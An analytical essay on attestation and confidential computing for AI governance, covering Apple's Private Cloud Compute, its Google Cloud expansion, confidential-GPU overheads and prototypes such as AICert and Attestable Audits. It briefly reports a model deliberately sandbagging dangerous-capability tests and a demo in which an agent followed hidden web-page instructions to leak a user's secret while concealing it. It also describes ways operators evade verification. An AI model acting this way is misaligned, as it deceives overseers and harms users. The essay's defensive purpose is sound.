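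The other addition is that Apple requires evidence from at least two roots of trust, made by independent companies, for any component that could leak users' data if compromised. An attacker who extracted Intel's signing key could forge a report from a protected virtual machine, but the forgery would fail if the phone or its agent also required a matching statement from Titan. The attacker would have to break two vendors' evidence about the same component, whereas breaking either vendor's evidence can be enough in the ordinary combination of Intel and Nvidia.

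InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* concludes that compromising Intel, Nvidia or Google alone would not break the chain. That may be right, but Apple's promise covers only components that could leak data, and its announcement does not specify which two vendors attest to which component. The pairing matters because Google makes Titan and owns the building. If Google were the attacker, a pairing of Titan and Intel would leave only Intel as an independent check. A governance scheme should publish its pairings and exclude any root of trust that belongs to the company under inspection.

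Apple also divided the work inside each server so that one flaw exposes less. A separate process is the first to read data from the network, where malformed requests do the most damage. The shared program that runs the model restarts after a short time, which limits how long an intruder could stay. The keys that prove the server's identity are kept in their own confidential virtual machine, which receives no outside input, so an attacker who broke into the AI program would still not have the keys needed to impersonate the server elsewhere. Apple's ledger of the Google hardware is meant to guard against tampered parts.

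Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, sees a business dependency on Google, whose technology underlies Apple's newest models. He also asks what happens if a government makes a demand of Google that Apple would have fought. Apple's control of the software should help, because devices would refuse any new software that Google was ordered to put on the servers. But Google has physical custody of the machines, so an order to tamper with the hardware is harder to rule out.

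Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) summarises a four-level scale for cloud AI that Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, presented at the Confidential Computing Summit in late June. At level 0, users depend on the provider's policies. Level 1 adds isolated servers with measured startup and tamper-resistant logs. Level 2 adds public verifiability and protection against the targeting of individuals. Level 3 adds defences against side channels and tampering in the hardware supply chain. Apple designed the scale and puts its own system at the top, so the scale is not neutral. It is still useful to a regulator because it shows that a service can offer genuine attestation and stop at level 1, where outsiders have nothing to check the measurements against.

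It is less clear how much of the design was working on a given date. Apple did not list the protections still missing when the summer preview began, so someone who used the service in June could not tell how far it fell short of the full design. On Apple's developer forum, a user asked in *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors* what evidence would show users where PCC had processed a given request. No one had replied by 13 June.

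Apple promised more technical detail at the summit, then an updated Security Guide and details of the research programme later in 2026. The summit talk took place, and Apple revised the guide in July, though this may not have been the full update it promised. As of 16 July, the June announcement was still the latest post about PCC on Apple's security research blog. Before the expansion can be treated as a finished example, outsiders need published binaries for the Google servers and research access to live ones. Until then, they have to rely mainly on Apple's and Google's descriptions.

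A governance scheme introduced in stages should improve on this, for example by listing the protections in force in each log entry. Verifiers could then refuse servers that lack the protections they need, and the public could see when each protection began.

### What confidential computing costs

AI companies will resist a scheme that significantly slows their servers, and published figures for the slowdown range from zero to more than half. Schambach and colleagues measured a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on one H200 GPU. Confidential mode cut its output by 62.8 percent when it handled one request at a time and by 35 percent when it handled 64 together.

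In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found much lower performance overhead on newer hardware with better software. They ran the same jobs with confidential computing on and off, on a single server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 34 to 39% less output |
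| One GPU, 72-billion-parameter model, modified software | Usually under 1% less output |
| Four GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% less output |
| Eight GPUs, the same 229-billion-parameter model | About 3% less output |
| Eight GPUs, training models of 41 to 43 billion parameters | 11 to 13% more time |

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. The slowdown comes from communication, starting with a delay of about 12 microseconds each time the processor sends the GPU an encrypted command. In one test with standard software, each step of generating text needed about 185 commands, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51 and cut output by a third. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a long series of commands once and replaying it with a single instruction.

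Standard software also loses time in confidential mode because it has to wait while each finished piece of text is copied back to the processor. Normally, the GPU starts on the next piece during the copy. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker so the GPU could carry on, which removed most of the 34 to 39 percent loss. The earlier H200 results may have had a similar cause, but the hardware and software differed too much to be sure.

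Encrypting traffic between GPUs slowed the connection by roughly 10 to 18 percent, and no software change removes that slowdown. Its effect depends on the job, because GPUs exchange a lot of data at once when reading a user's prompt but little at each step when writing the answer. On eight GPUs, the performance loss was 14.4 percent for answers of 256 tokens (the word fragments that models produce) and 1.1 percent for answers of 2,048. Single runs varied by about two percentage points, so small differences are unreliable, but the loss clearly shrinks as answers get longer. A classifier that reads long documents and answers "yes" or "no" would probably slow down more than a chatbot.

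Training slows down more than answering requests does because it requires constant exchanges between GPUs. With a 13 percent slowdown, a 30-day job on one such server would take about 34 days. In one case, training that used a compact 8-bit number format took 24 percent longer, because the format speeds up the arithmetic and communication therefore made up a larger share of the total time.

For a service that needs 1,000 GPUs, a 3 percent loss means buying about 31 more, and a 35 percent loss means buying about 540 more. A regulator could reasonably ask the service to accept the smaller loss but should expect strong opposition to the larger one, so it should help get the modified software into common use before making attestation compulsory.

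Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low number, but they describe their method in detail and report the unfavourable results too. They tested one server, did not time the attestation itself, and did not test whether the protections would withstand an attack. Their figures also don't cover attestation across large training clusters. Training at that scale relies on direct transfers between GPUs in different servers, which confidential mode on this hardware blocks.

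## Choosing governance claims that a software measurement can support

An AI company could install the right chips, pass every check and still break the rules, because a measurement identifies the program a server has loaded, not what the program does. People still have to work that out. Some claims leave far more of that work to people than others do, and a regulator should know which ones before writing them into a rule.

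### Knowing the program without knowing what it does

Husain and Nguyen reduce the decision a PCC device makes to one line:

A(B) = VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ L

B is the program on the server, m(B) is the program's measurement, L is the log, and A(B) means that the device accepts the server. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∈ means "is in".

A regulator usually wants to know how a server's software behaves, such as whether it keeps copies of the data it processes. Checking that the software is listed in a log doesn't test this. If a log lists 40 releases and one of them keeps copies, a server running that release still passes. A regulator could instead use a shorter list of releases that its own inspectors have approved, and the check would then be as reliable as their inspection.

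Computer scientists have known about this limit since at least 2004, when Haldar, Chandra and Franz pointed out that nobody checks a remote computer just to learn that it runs Outlook 5.1 (quoted in Husain and Nguyen). People want to know whether the mail program obeys some security policy, and for that they end up trusting whoever wrote it.

Running a large program inside a small one can reduce inspectors' work. If the small program gives the large one no disk or network access, inspectors need to read only the small program to confirm that the large one can't keep data or send it out. Husain and Nguyen recommend limits like these for PCC's handling of photographs. They would have PCC use only temporary memory, with storage and outgoing connections switched off unless the job needs them and an independent auditor has checked them.

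Confinement does not help with claims about how well something works, such as whether a safety filter recognises a request for help with a nerve agent. If the filter is itself an AI model, inspectors have to test it, because nobody can reliably work out a model's behaviour from its weights.

### A listed program that kept the photographs

Husain and Nguyen also ran an experiment to show how much the acceptance rule can miss. They set up two small server programs and a client that checked them on one computer. A signing key stood in for the secure hardware, and a signed Merkle tree stood in for the log. Both programs took a photograph, resized it, recompressed it and sent it back. The second program also performed one step of AI training on a 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph and saved part of the result.

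The log contained both programs' measurements, and the client accepted both programs for all 27 test photographs. For each photograph, the two programs returned pictures that were identical byte for byte. When the researchers removed the second program's measurement from the log, the client refused that program, so the checks were working.

The second program saved part of a gradient, which is the set of numbers that a training step uses to adjust a model. A gradient can contain the picture, even though it looks like a technical by-product. In this network, the gradient for each of a neuron's weights equals one pixel value multiplied by the gradient for the neuron's bias (a constant that the neuron adds). Suppose the bias gradient is 0.5 and the first three pixel values are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. The weight gradients are then 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the pixel values back.

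A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, which fill 48 KB at four bytes each. The program kept about that much for each photograph. The researchers rebuilt all 27 small pictures with a maximum error of 0.00000006 per pixel. An outsider would have had trouble noticing the extra work. The second program's median response was at most 2.1 milliseconds slower than the first's over five runs, and the gradient added 57 milliseconds to a 1,650-millisecond job for a 94 MB photograph.

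The exact reconstruction needs a separate gradient for each photograph and a network with a suitable first layer. Ordinary training often meets neither condition, but a developer who wanted to hide a copy could choose to meet both.

These results are not evidence about what Apple does, because the experiment did not use PCC or Apple's research tools. PCC also has defences that the test servers lacked. For example, PCC servers discard the encryption keys for their data volume at every restart, so a gradient saved there would become unreadable unless the program could also send it elsewhere.

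The log worked as intended. It kept a permanent record of the rogue program, and anyone who read that program would have found the code that computed and saved the gradient. But nobody read it in the experiment. If nobody reads the logged programs, the operator can run anything it is willing to list, and the log can at most be used afterwards to prove which program was responsible.

The experiment also suggests that a rule should be worded to cover everything a program derives from the data, because a ban on keeping "photographs" might not cover the gradient. A regulator worried about unauthorised training should also note that this program was training a model on a server whose stated purpose was to process pictures.

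### Sorting claims by the support a log gives them

| Claim | Support from a log | What people still have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| A named evaluation ran on the model with this hash and gave this score | Strong | Whether the evaluation is any good, and whether the company hid worse runs |
| This model came from further training of that base model on that dataset | Strong, for the recorded step | What the dataset contains, and how the developer made the base model |
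| This server serves only that model | Middling | Whether the serving program really refuses other weights, and what else shapes the answers |
| Every request goes through the agreed safeguards | Middling | Whether any route avoids the filter, and how well the filter works |
| No prohibited training took place anywhere | Weak | What every other machine was doing, and what the listed programs do besides their stated job |

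One genuine record is enough to prove that an evaluation took place. No number of genuine records can prove that nothing happened somewhere else.

A company could abuse even the evaluation claim by running the same test many times and logging only the best result. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 20 runs will on average be about 3.7 points above the typical score. The company should have to log the start of every run before its result exists, and inspectors should ask about any run logged without a result.

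A model may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, as *Attestable Audits* mentions. The record of the low score would be accurate, but a regulator would be wrong to conclude from it that the model was harmless.

*Attestable Audits* describes a workable way to support the claim that a server serves only one model. The serving program fetches the audit record from the log, hashes the weights it is about to load, and stops if the hash differs from the one in the record. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the model, the model's audit score and the user's prompt. A user who later catches the model misbehaving could take that statement to a regulator as proof that the audit missed something.

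A claim that a company runs only the approved model is hard to verify, because the company could run that model on the server that inspectors check and send some customers to a different machine. Customers would notice if their own software checked the attestation, as iPhones do with PCC, but a regulator looking at a single server would not. Besides the model's weights, its answers depend on the hidden instructions, tools and adapters that companies add. Adapters are small files of extra weights that change the model's behaviour. The claim has to name all of these, or the operator can change them without violating it.

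Legitimate changes also cause problems, because a hash cannot show how much a model has changed. Altering one weight produces a completely different value, just as replacing the whole model does. Companies often compress a model by storing its weights with less precision, which changes nearly every number in the file. *Attestable Audits* handles this by compressing the model inside the protected environment and logging a record that links the old hash to the new one.

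Such a record proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves like the original. In that paper's tests, the compressed model answered 51.4 percent of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model, although the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. A regulator should insist on evaluating the version that customers use.

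The safeguards claim can build on the evaluation claim, because a developer can test a filter and log its score and hash as it would for any other model. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that the serving program sends every request through the filter with that hash.

A software measurement cannot support the general claim that no large training run took place, partly because some machines may be unreported. A narrower claim is more realistic, for example that 5,000 listed chips ran one approved release for answering requests throughout March. Even that claim depends on somebody having read the release, because a training step can easily fit inside software with another purpose, as Husain and Nguyen's second program shows.

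### A certificate that strangers rely on

Most PCC requests end with an answer to the person who asked. Apple Reference Image, a camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max that Apple (2026) described on 15 September, ends with a certificate meant for other people. A newspaper editor who receives a photograph from a war zone wants to know that it came from a real camera at a certain time and that nobody has altered it. The process has five steps:

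1. The camera's sensor starts in a special mode and signs the raw pixels as soon as it captures them, before the phone's software can change anything.
2. The phone's Secure Enclave signs a few facts that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length.
3. The phone adds two timestamps from an Apple service, one that it fetched before the photograph and one that it fetched afterwards. Phones fetch a new one every 15 minutes on average.
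4. If the photographer later wants a certified picture, the phone uploads this "digital negative" to PCC, which checks the signatures and turns the raw data into a viewable image.
5. Apple's signing service signs the image after PCC has validated it.

*Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's argument that experts can confirm that PCC does not alter a photograph because they can examine the software that develops it. Like a claim about an evaluation, this is a claim that a known program took a particular input and produced a particular output. Apple's photo feature is evidence that a company will build a product on this kind of claim.

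Apple's Reference Image also has the weakness of such claims, because someone could display a fake picture on a good screen and photograph it. Every signature would be valid, since the sensor did capture that light. Developers raised this objection soon after the announcement, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Apple runs a fraud check on the raw data, but Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, notes that Apple's technical description does not specify whether the check looks for photographs of screens. Evaluators face a similar problem with a model that recognises when it is being tested, because a genuine record of the test may not show how the model behaves outside it.

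The fraud check is an AI model, and Apple keeps its workings private. Gregory, who has worked on trustworthy cameras for human rights groups and whom Apple briefed before the launch, considers this defensible because publishing them would help forgers. Evaluators have the same reason to keep test questions secret. In both cases, a log could hold a hash of the secret part, so that any change to it between certificates would be detectable.

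Apple can revoke a single photograph or every photograph from one sensor. Evaluation records need an equivalent. If a laboratory discovers that its test questions leaked into training data, it should be able to withdraw every score based on them in one entry. It should be able to do the same for every score from a machine whose key was stolen.

Other parts of the design suit photographers better than regulators. The same Apple signature appears on every reference image, so it does not identify the camera. *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Apple's concern that photographers in conflict zones should not have to give up their anonymity to prove that a picture is real. An AI inspector, however, will normally want to know which machine produced a result. The editor also has to trust Apple's signing service to sign only what PCC has approved. A governance certificate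 should include the server's attestation and its log entry number, so that anyone relying on the certificate can check both directly.

Husain and Nguyen also examined Apple's privacy notice for the feature. PCC passes sensor identifiers and some of the photograph's metadata to Apple, and Apple may keep some records after the user turns the feature off. Nothing in the notice suggests that Apple keeps the raw pixels. Still, an inspector would want a complete list of what leaves the server, with a retention period for each item.

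### Prototypes built for governance

Several groups have built small prototypes of governance claims. Two came from Mithril Security, a French start-up, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

The earlier of the two, the Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023), describes a "custodian" who leases a valuable model to a "borrower" it does not trust, for example one country leasing to an ally. The model runs on the borrower's own servers inside an Intel enclave, so the borrower cannot read the weights. The custodian receives trustworthy figures on how much the borrower uses the model and can switch it off. The institute and its partner, Mithril Security, acknowledged that the prototype was not ready to deploy, because it ran on ordinary processors and certain hardware attacks still needed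 countermeasures. The public record for the code, Mithril Security's *aigovtool* (2023), shows no changes between the day of the announcement and April 2025.

Their second project, AICert, supports a claim about how a developer made a model. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component found in most servers that records measurements as the machine starts and can sign them. The developer specifies exact versions of a base model and a dataset, each pinned by a hash. AICert then starts a virtual machine in Microsoft's cloud from a fixed system image, and the developer's software checks the measurements before sending the training settings. The training program has no outside connection while it runs, so it can use only the model and data the machine gathered at the start. At the end, the developer gets the new weights and a certificate that ties them to the inputs. Millet writes in *AICert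 v1.0* that the TPM's attestation key certifies the result, so outsiders cannot forge it.

The measured image includes the network restrictions, so loosening them would change the measurement, and the developer's software would end the connection. This is a good small example of confinement because an inspector can read the network rules in a few minutes.

Aguirre and Millet (2024) write in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that the prototype covers only fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and works only with data that is publicly available online. They add that nobody outside had audited it or tested how well it resists attack. They go too far in writing that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning used no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoors. The certificate can show which dataset the developer used, but someone has to inspect that dataset to find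 out whether it contains copyrighted or poisoned material, as Mithril Security acknowledges in the documentation for *AICert* (2023).

AICert appears to be dormant. Its documentation warns against using it in production, and by May 2025 nobody had changed the public code for almost a year. H Company, a French developer of AI agents, acquired Mithril Security that month.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a pilot that OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran with staff from the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic did not want to reveal a model, and the institute did not want to reveal its test questions. Both used harmless substitutes for the pilot: GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows from a public set of biology questions.

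Each side first published a "mock" version of its material, in the right format but with invented contents, so that a researcher could write the evaluation program without seeing the original. Both sides then read and signed that program. An enclave on an Nvidia H100 GPU received the real model and questions over encrypted connections, ran the program, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

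The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. With a real model, many tests and several lawyers, agreeing would surely take up an even larger share of the time. The researcher could also see the model's full design, which a company would want to hide. Trask and colleagues left that problem, and evaluations on clusters of many GPUs, for later work. A test with GPT-2 and five questions provides very little evidence about security at scale, but it shows that two organisations can agree on a joint computation in one sitting.

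*Attestable Audits*, from the University of Cambridge, adds the transparency log. Its prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B in an Amazon enclave and tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The scores were usable, but the model ran at only 1.84 tokens per second in the enclave, compared with 202 on a GPU. Every 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The often-quoted figure of about 22 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave.

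Most of that cost comes from running the model without a GPU. The Cambridge team expected a version on GPUs with confidential computing to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. That estimate looks pessimistic, since Asad and Grunseid measured losses of a few percent on newer Nvidia hardware. The Cambridge team had yet to build the GPU version when its paper appeared in 2025.

The team also suggests running an audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. However, this exposes the model and the questions to flaws in every maker's hardware, and one broken enclave is enough to leak them. A leak hardly matters if the benchmark is public and the model is open, but for a secret model, a regulator would have to weigh stronger proof against a greater risk of theft.

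None of these prototypes ran one of the most capable models of its day, and none was tested against an operator trying to cheat. They are good evidence that the evaluation claim is feasible, but much weaker evidence for any claim about everything a company does.

### Proving facts about software that must stay secret

Apple can publish its server binaries because they contain few of its secrets. AI companies and governments will not publish weights or training code, because the weights are the product and anyone who obtained them could use the model without its safeguards. A governance scheme therefore has to prove facts about files the public will never see, which it can do in several ways.

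| Method | Who sees the secret material | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Logging only a hash | Nobody outside the company | When the file changed |
| Inspection in a sealed facility | A few approved inspectors | The inspectors' signed finding |
| Mutual verification of code | Nobody, although both sides read the program that handles it | The program's hash and the agreed result |
| Logged disclosure | Whoever a log entry names as the recipient | That an entry exists, and its contents if the rules allow |

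Logging only a file's hash commits the company to that file, even if inspectors don't get access to it until two years later. In the same way, a log entry commits Apple to binaries it has not yet published. Hashing a terabyte model, with a trillion weights at one byte each, takes about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second.

A hash hides a file's contents only if they are hard to guess. Suppose a company logs the hash of a safety filter's threshold, which lies between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. A rival can hash all 101 possible values and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by appending a long random number to the threshold before hashing and revealing both to inspectors later. Even a plain hash of a model's weights, which are hard to guess, lets anyone who already has a copy of the model confirm that a server is using it. This could embarrass a company that had presented an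 open model as its own.

A company could use a small Merkle tree, the same structure used for transparency logs, to record the weights, the hidden instructions, the adapters and the filter as separate entries, and log only the root. If a regulator later asked about the hidden instructions, the company could reveal that entry with the hashes needed to compute the root. The regulator would know that the instructions belonged to the logged system and would learn nothing about the weights.

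A commitment is useful only if someone can eventually open it. If no outsider ever examines the file, its hash proves only that the file hasn't changed, not that the model in it is permitted.

**Inspection in a sealed facility** lets outsiders read the code without taking a copy. Inspectors work in a room with no network connection and leave with only a signed finding. If the build is reproducible, they build the program themselves and compare its measurement with the log. The room needs GPUs because inspectors learn about a model mainly by running it.

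Britain tried something similar with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. From 2010, security-cleared staff at a Huawei-funded centre examined the company's source code for the British authorities. The centre's oversight board reported in 2018 and 2019 that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not confirm that British networks were running the code it had examined. A measurement log would help with that problem, but not with poor code quality, which the board also criticised.

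OpenMined's participants used **mutual verification of code**, in which each side keeps its own secrets and reads only the program that will handle both sets. Each side has a strong reason to read carefully, since a hidden leak would benefit the other, whereas a hired reviewer has less at stake. The method suits evaluations, where the shared program can be short, but not a company's full serving software, which is long, changes constantly and is itself a secret. Both sides also have to trust the enclave's maker, and a Chinese ministry may not want to rely on an American chip.

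**Logged disclosure** controls what leaves a confidential system. Shiina and colleagues built CORDE to keep users' data inside unless the system first "declares" it. Each declaration records which user the data came from, the exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason. CORDE must receive confirmation that the declaration is in the log before it sends anything.

In a demonstration of CORDE, a user told an AI agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained hidden instructions to send the secret to another address and not mention it. The agent followed them and told the user only the opening hours. CORDE did not stop the leak, but the user could find it in the log. In tests on an H100 GPU with an agent that made frequent outside calls, logging added about half a percent in extra time.

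A company that must report dangerous requests to a regulator could use the same method to prove to its customers that it had passed on nothing else. If inspectors worked inside a sealed facility, the company could also use the method to read each of their reports in full before it left. A strict size limit would protect the model's weights, because smuggling out a terabyte in reports of at most 10 KB would take 100 million reports. The limit would not protect a short secret, such as a training technique that an inspector could describe in one paragraph.

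CORDE assumes that the operator will avoid anything that would look bad in the log. An operator who did not care could declare an encrypted message that only it could read, and the log entry would be complete and accurate but useless to anyone checking it. The assumption may hold for a business that depends on its customers' trust, but not for a government that expects to be accused of cheating anyway. In such cases, the inspected program should be able to output only a few fixed formats, such as a score or a yes or no.

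A combination of methods would support most governance claims better than any single method. The company could commit to the weights with a hash, both sides could verify the short evaluation program, and a few inspectors could read the serving software in a sealed room. Anything that left the room would go through the log.

### One log entry, field by field

Suppose a company wants to prove that its model refuses requests for help with chemical weapons. An independent laboratory has 500 secret test requests, and the model refuses 491. The numbers below are invented, and the hashes are shortened to four characters.

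| Field | Example | What a verifier does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Evaluation result | Applies the rules for evaluations |
| Model | 7c1e, the root of a small tree covering weights, adapters, hidden instructions and filter | Compares it with the value that customers' servers report |
| Origin | Entry 1,204, which records the compression of a larger model | Traces the model back to the original |
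| Evaluation program | a93b | Confirms that both sides signed this exact program |
| Test requests | 52d0, made with a secret random number | Can confirm later that the laboratory used the agreed requests |
| Run settings | One attempt per request, no tools | Judges whether the test resembles ordinary use |
| System software | e41f; startup options and extensions all zeros | Compares it with the approved system image |
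| Start of run | Entry 1,377 | Looks for other starts that have no result |
| Earliest time | The log's root at entry 1,380 | Knows that the run finished after that root existed |
| Result | 491 of 500 refused | Compares it with the required score |
| Attestation | Signed reports from the processor and GPU | Checks the signatures and all the hashes above |
| Signatures | The laboratory and two inspectors | Knows whom to hold responsible |
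| Expiry | 90 days after logging | Rejects the entry after that date |

The model field covers more than the weights, so the company cannot pass the test with strict hidden instructions and then serve customers with loose ones. If it changes any part, the root changes and the evaluation does not cover the new system. The run settings are in plain text so that readers can judge them. For example, a model that refuses a request once may comply on the tenth attempt, and readers can see from the entry that the test did not include ten attempts.

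The zeros in the system software field come from AICert. Its sample measurements include two registers for startup options and system extensions, and both contain only zeros because the developers want neither in use. Any other value would reveal an addition missing from the approved image, even if the inspectors had never seen it before.

The time fields copy the idea behind Apple's two timestamps. The evaluation program includes the log's latest root in its results, so the results can't have been written before that root existed. The log's witnesses then countersign a new root that includes the finished entry, which sets the latest possible time without anyone having to trust the clock on the company's server.

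To create the attestation, the evaluation program hashes all the fields from the model to the result after the run and has the processor include that hash in its signed report. If the company later changed 491 to 499, the fields would no longer produce the same hash. The laboratory adds its own signature because the processor's report doesn't show whether the test was good. By signing, the laboratory takes responsibility for problems such as requests that turn out to be too easy.

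When a verifier (a customer's software or an inspector) contacts a server, the server reports the root of its loaded model, 7c1e. The verifier then looks for an unexpired entry with that root and a high enough score, and rejects the server if it finds none.

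## Proving the hardware is genuine and counting all of it

A verifier trusts a server's report because a processor signed it. If the signing key were on a laptop instead, someone could use it to sign a report containing the hash of an approved model without loading that model. A governance scheme therefore has to establish that each key is inside a genuine chip. It also has to find the chips whose keys never sign anything, which Apple has never needed to do.

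### How Apple vouches for a server

Apple starts at the factory, where it inventories each PCC server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. If Apple later suspects that someone has added or swapped a part, it can compare the server with the images.

Apple checks the server again when it reaches the data centre. Several Apple teams compare data from independent sources, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process.

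In the last step, Apple issues each server's certificate at a ceremony, which it describes in the audit report by Ernst & Young (EY). People from three separate Apple teams must take part. One ceremony may cover thousands of servers, so a software toolkit automates most of the process, and the participants first confirm that they have an approved version of the toolkit. Each server must pass five checks. The toolkit also retrieves the server's software measurements and compares them with the transparency log. Apple's offline certificate authority then signs a certificate for keys that depend on a unique identity inside the server's Secure Enclave.

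The toolkit can also print every request and response for one check on one server, so an auditor can repeat the check by hand. A governance scheme should copy this feature because it lets inspectors test the toolkit instead of trusting it.

### A key with no chip behind it

When Apple released its research tools in October 2024, the software developer Mike Hearn argued that all of this still depends on Apple's word. Every attestation scheme relies on a record asserting that a certain key came from inside a certain kind of chip, and he knew of no good way to prove that assertion. Apple could abuse this as follows:

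1. It generates a key on an ordinary computer.
2. Its certificate authority certifies the key as if it belonged to a PCC server.
3. The computer copies the measurement of a genuine release from the public log and signs a report containing it.
4. An iPhone finds a valid certificate, a valid signature and a listed measurement, so it encrypts its request for a computer that can do anything with it.

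The software log cannot expose this trick, because the release in the report is a real one.

Hearn thinks ordinary confidential computing is safer in this respect because one company makes the chips and another runs them. A cloud provider that uses Intel processors doesn't have Intel's signing keys, while Intel has no access to the users' data and generally doesn't know which chip a given customer is using. On PCC's original servers, Apple fills both roles.

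He credits Apple for its safeguards and expects them to help in many situations, but he doubts that they would survive a sufficiently powerful order to Apple. For them to hold, either employees would have to become whistleblowers, or the outside auditor would have to be willing and able to shut down Apple Intelligence.

The outside observer is only a partial answer to Hearn. Apple's launch post does not name the observer or mention any power to stop a certificate. An observer makes it harder to slip a fake server into a ceremony, but cannot see a certificate that Apple issues at another time. Apple has a separate control to confirm that its offline signing devices have issued nothing outside the ceremonies. For example, if a device had made 8,000 signatures but the ceremony records covered only 7,999, someone would have to account for the other one. This is a good defence against a dishonest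 employee, but it would not reveal a second copy of the signing key, which Apple as a company could have made at the start.

### What the auditors examined

Apple lists four audit reports, each covering 12 months, and says it issues a new one every quarter. The earliest report from EY runs from 31 July 2024 to 31 July 2025, and the latest of the four runs from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, so together they cover 21 months.

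The audits cover the provisioning system, which is how Apple checks, certifies and protects the servers. EY assessed Apple's controls against professional criteria for security, processing integrity and confidentiality. It concluded that the controls were effective throughout both periods and gave "reasonable assurance" that Apple had met its commitments.

EY's opinion has important exclusions. It does not cover the integrity of Apple's AI services or Apple's wider cybersecurity programme, and the examination did not extend to Apple's devices. Even before the move to Google, PCC used some data centres that Apple did not own, where Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC provided physical security. EY did not test that security. Instead, Apple reads those companies' own audit reports once a year. All four of EY's examination periods ended before June 2026, so none of EY's reports covers PCC's servers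 in Google's data centres.

For Hearn's purposes, the audits are decent evidence that the ceremony worked as designed, and that carelessness or one rogue employee would probably not have produced a false certificate. They are much weaker evidence about Apple itself, because Apple's management defined the system's boundaries and chose the criteria. The audits would not cover a key that Apple made outside that system.

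A regulator could not accept an audit on these terms. The reports are for Apple, its business customers and members of its security research device programme. Other readers must agree not to rely on them and to limits on what they say about them in public. The earliest report is dated six months after the end of the period it covers, though the latest took only eight weeks. A governance audit would need a scope that the regulator chooses, a deadline, and an auditor who answers to the regulator.

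### The ledger of Google's hardware

Apple's append-only ledger of the Google Cloud hardware could also help expose a fake machine. Any entry Apple added for the machine would remain as evidence, and anyone who could compare the ledger with the certificates in use might notice if the machine was missing.

This would answer Hearn better if outsiders could make the comparison. Apple's announcement does not specify who may read the ledger or whether iPhones check it before sending a request. False entries in an append-only ledger are also permanent, so somebody has to go into the building and match the entries to machines.

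The move to Google's data centres helps more than the ledger does. The keys in those servers come from Intel, Nvidia and Google, so Apple cannot convincingly fake one by itself. That is close to the separation Hearn wanted, although Google now possesses the machines, and Apple's own chips still handle other requests.

The same separation helps a regulator whenever an AI company uses Nvidia's chips, because the company cannot certify its own keys. There is no such separation when Google trains its models on its own TPUs. Google would then be in the position Hearn criticised, and a regulator would want an outsider to witness how the keys are put into the chips.

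Inspectors could also test for fake keys. They would pick certificates at random and ask the operator to take them to the machine that matches each one. They would then disconnect the machine from the network and have it sign a fresh random number. Disconnecting the machine ensures that the signature can't come from a key stored elsewhere, such as on a laptop in another building.

### How many machines to check

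Suppose a fraction f of the machines on a list break a rule, whether by having a fake key or by running forbidden software. One random check misses them with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss with probability (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. To get a 95 percent chance of finding at least one offender, inspectors have to bring that number down to 0.05, which takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

checks, rounded up.

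| Share of listed machines that break the rule | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The formula is approximately 3 divided by f. The length of the list hardly matters if it is much longer than the sample, so 299 checks are enough for 100,000 machines or for a million. For a short list, the formula overestimates the number of checks because inspectors need not check any machine twice. If ten machines in a list of 1,000 break the rule, 258 checks are enough, but if only one does, inspectors have to check 950.

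Random checks look promising for enforcing a limit on large training runs, because such runs need many chips. If a company lists 100,000 chips and uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden run, checking 59 chips at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 5,000. If the company lists a million chips and still uses 5,000 for the run, a 95 percent chance requires 598 checks.

The arithmetic assumes that checking a machine doing forbidden work always detects that work. If a check detects it only half the time, inspectors need about twice as many checks. The arithmetic also assumes that the operator cannot predict which machines inspectors will choose or stop the forbidden work before they arrive.

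### The machines that never report

Suppose a company lists 10,000 chips, uses all of them within the rules, and does its forbidden training on 2,000 unlisted chips in a different building. Among the listed chips f is zero, so the probability of missing the violation is 1<sup>n</sup>, which is 1 even if inspectors examine all 10,000.

PCC users don't have to worry about unlisted machines, because a machine that never reports receives no requests it can read. If Google had 2,000 unlisted machines next to the PCC servers, Apple's users would be no worse off.

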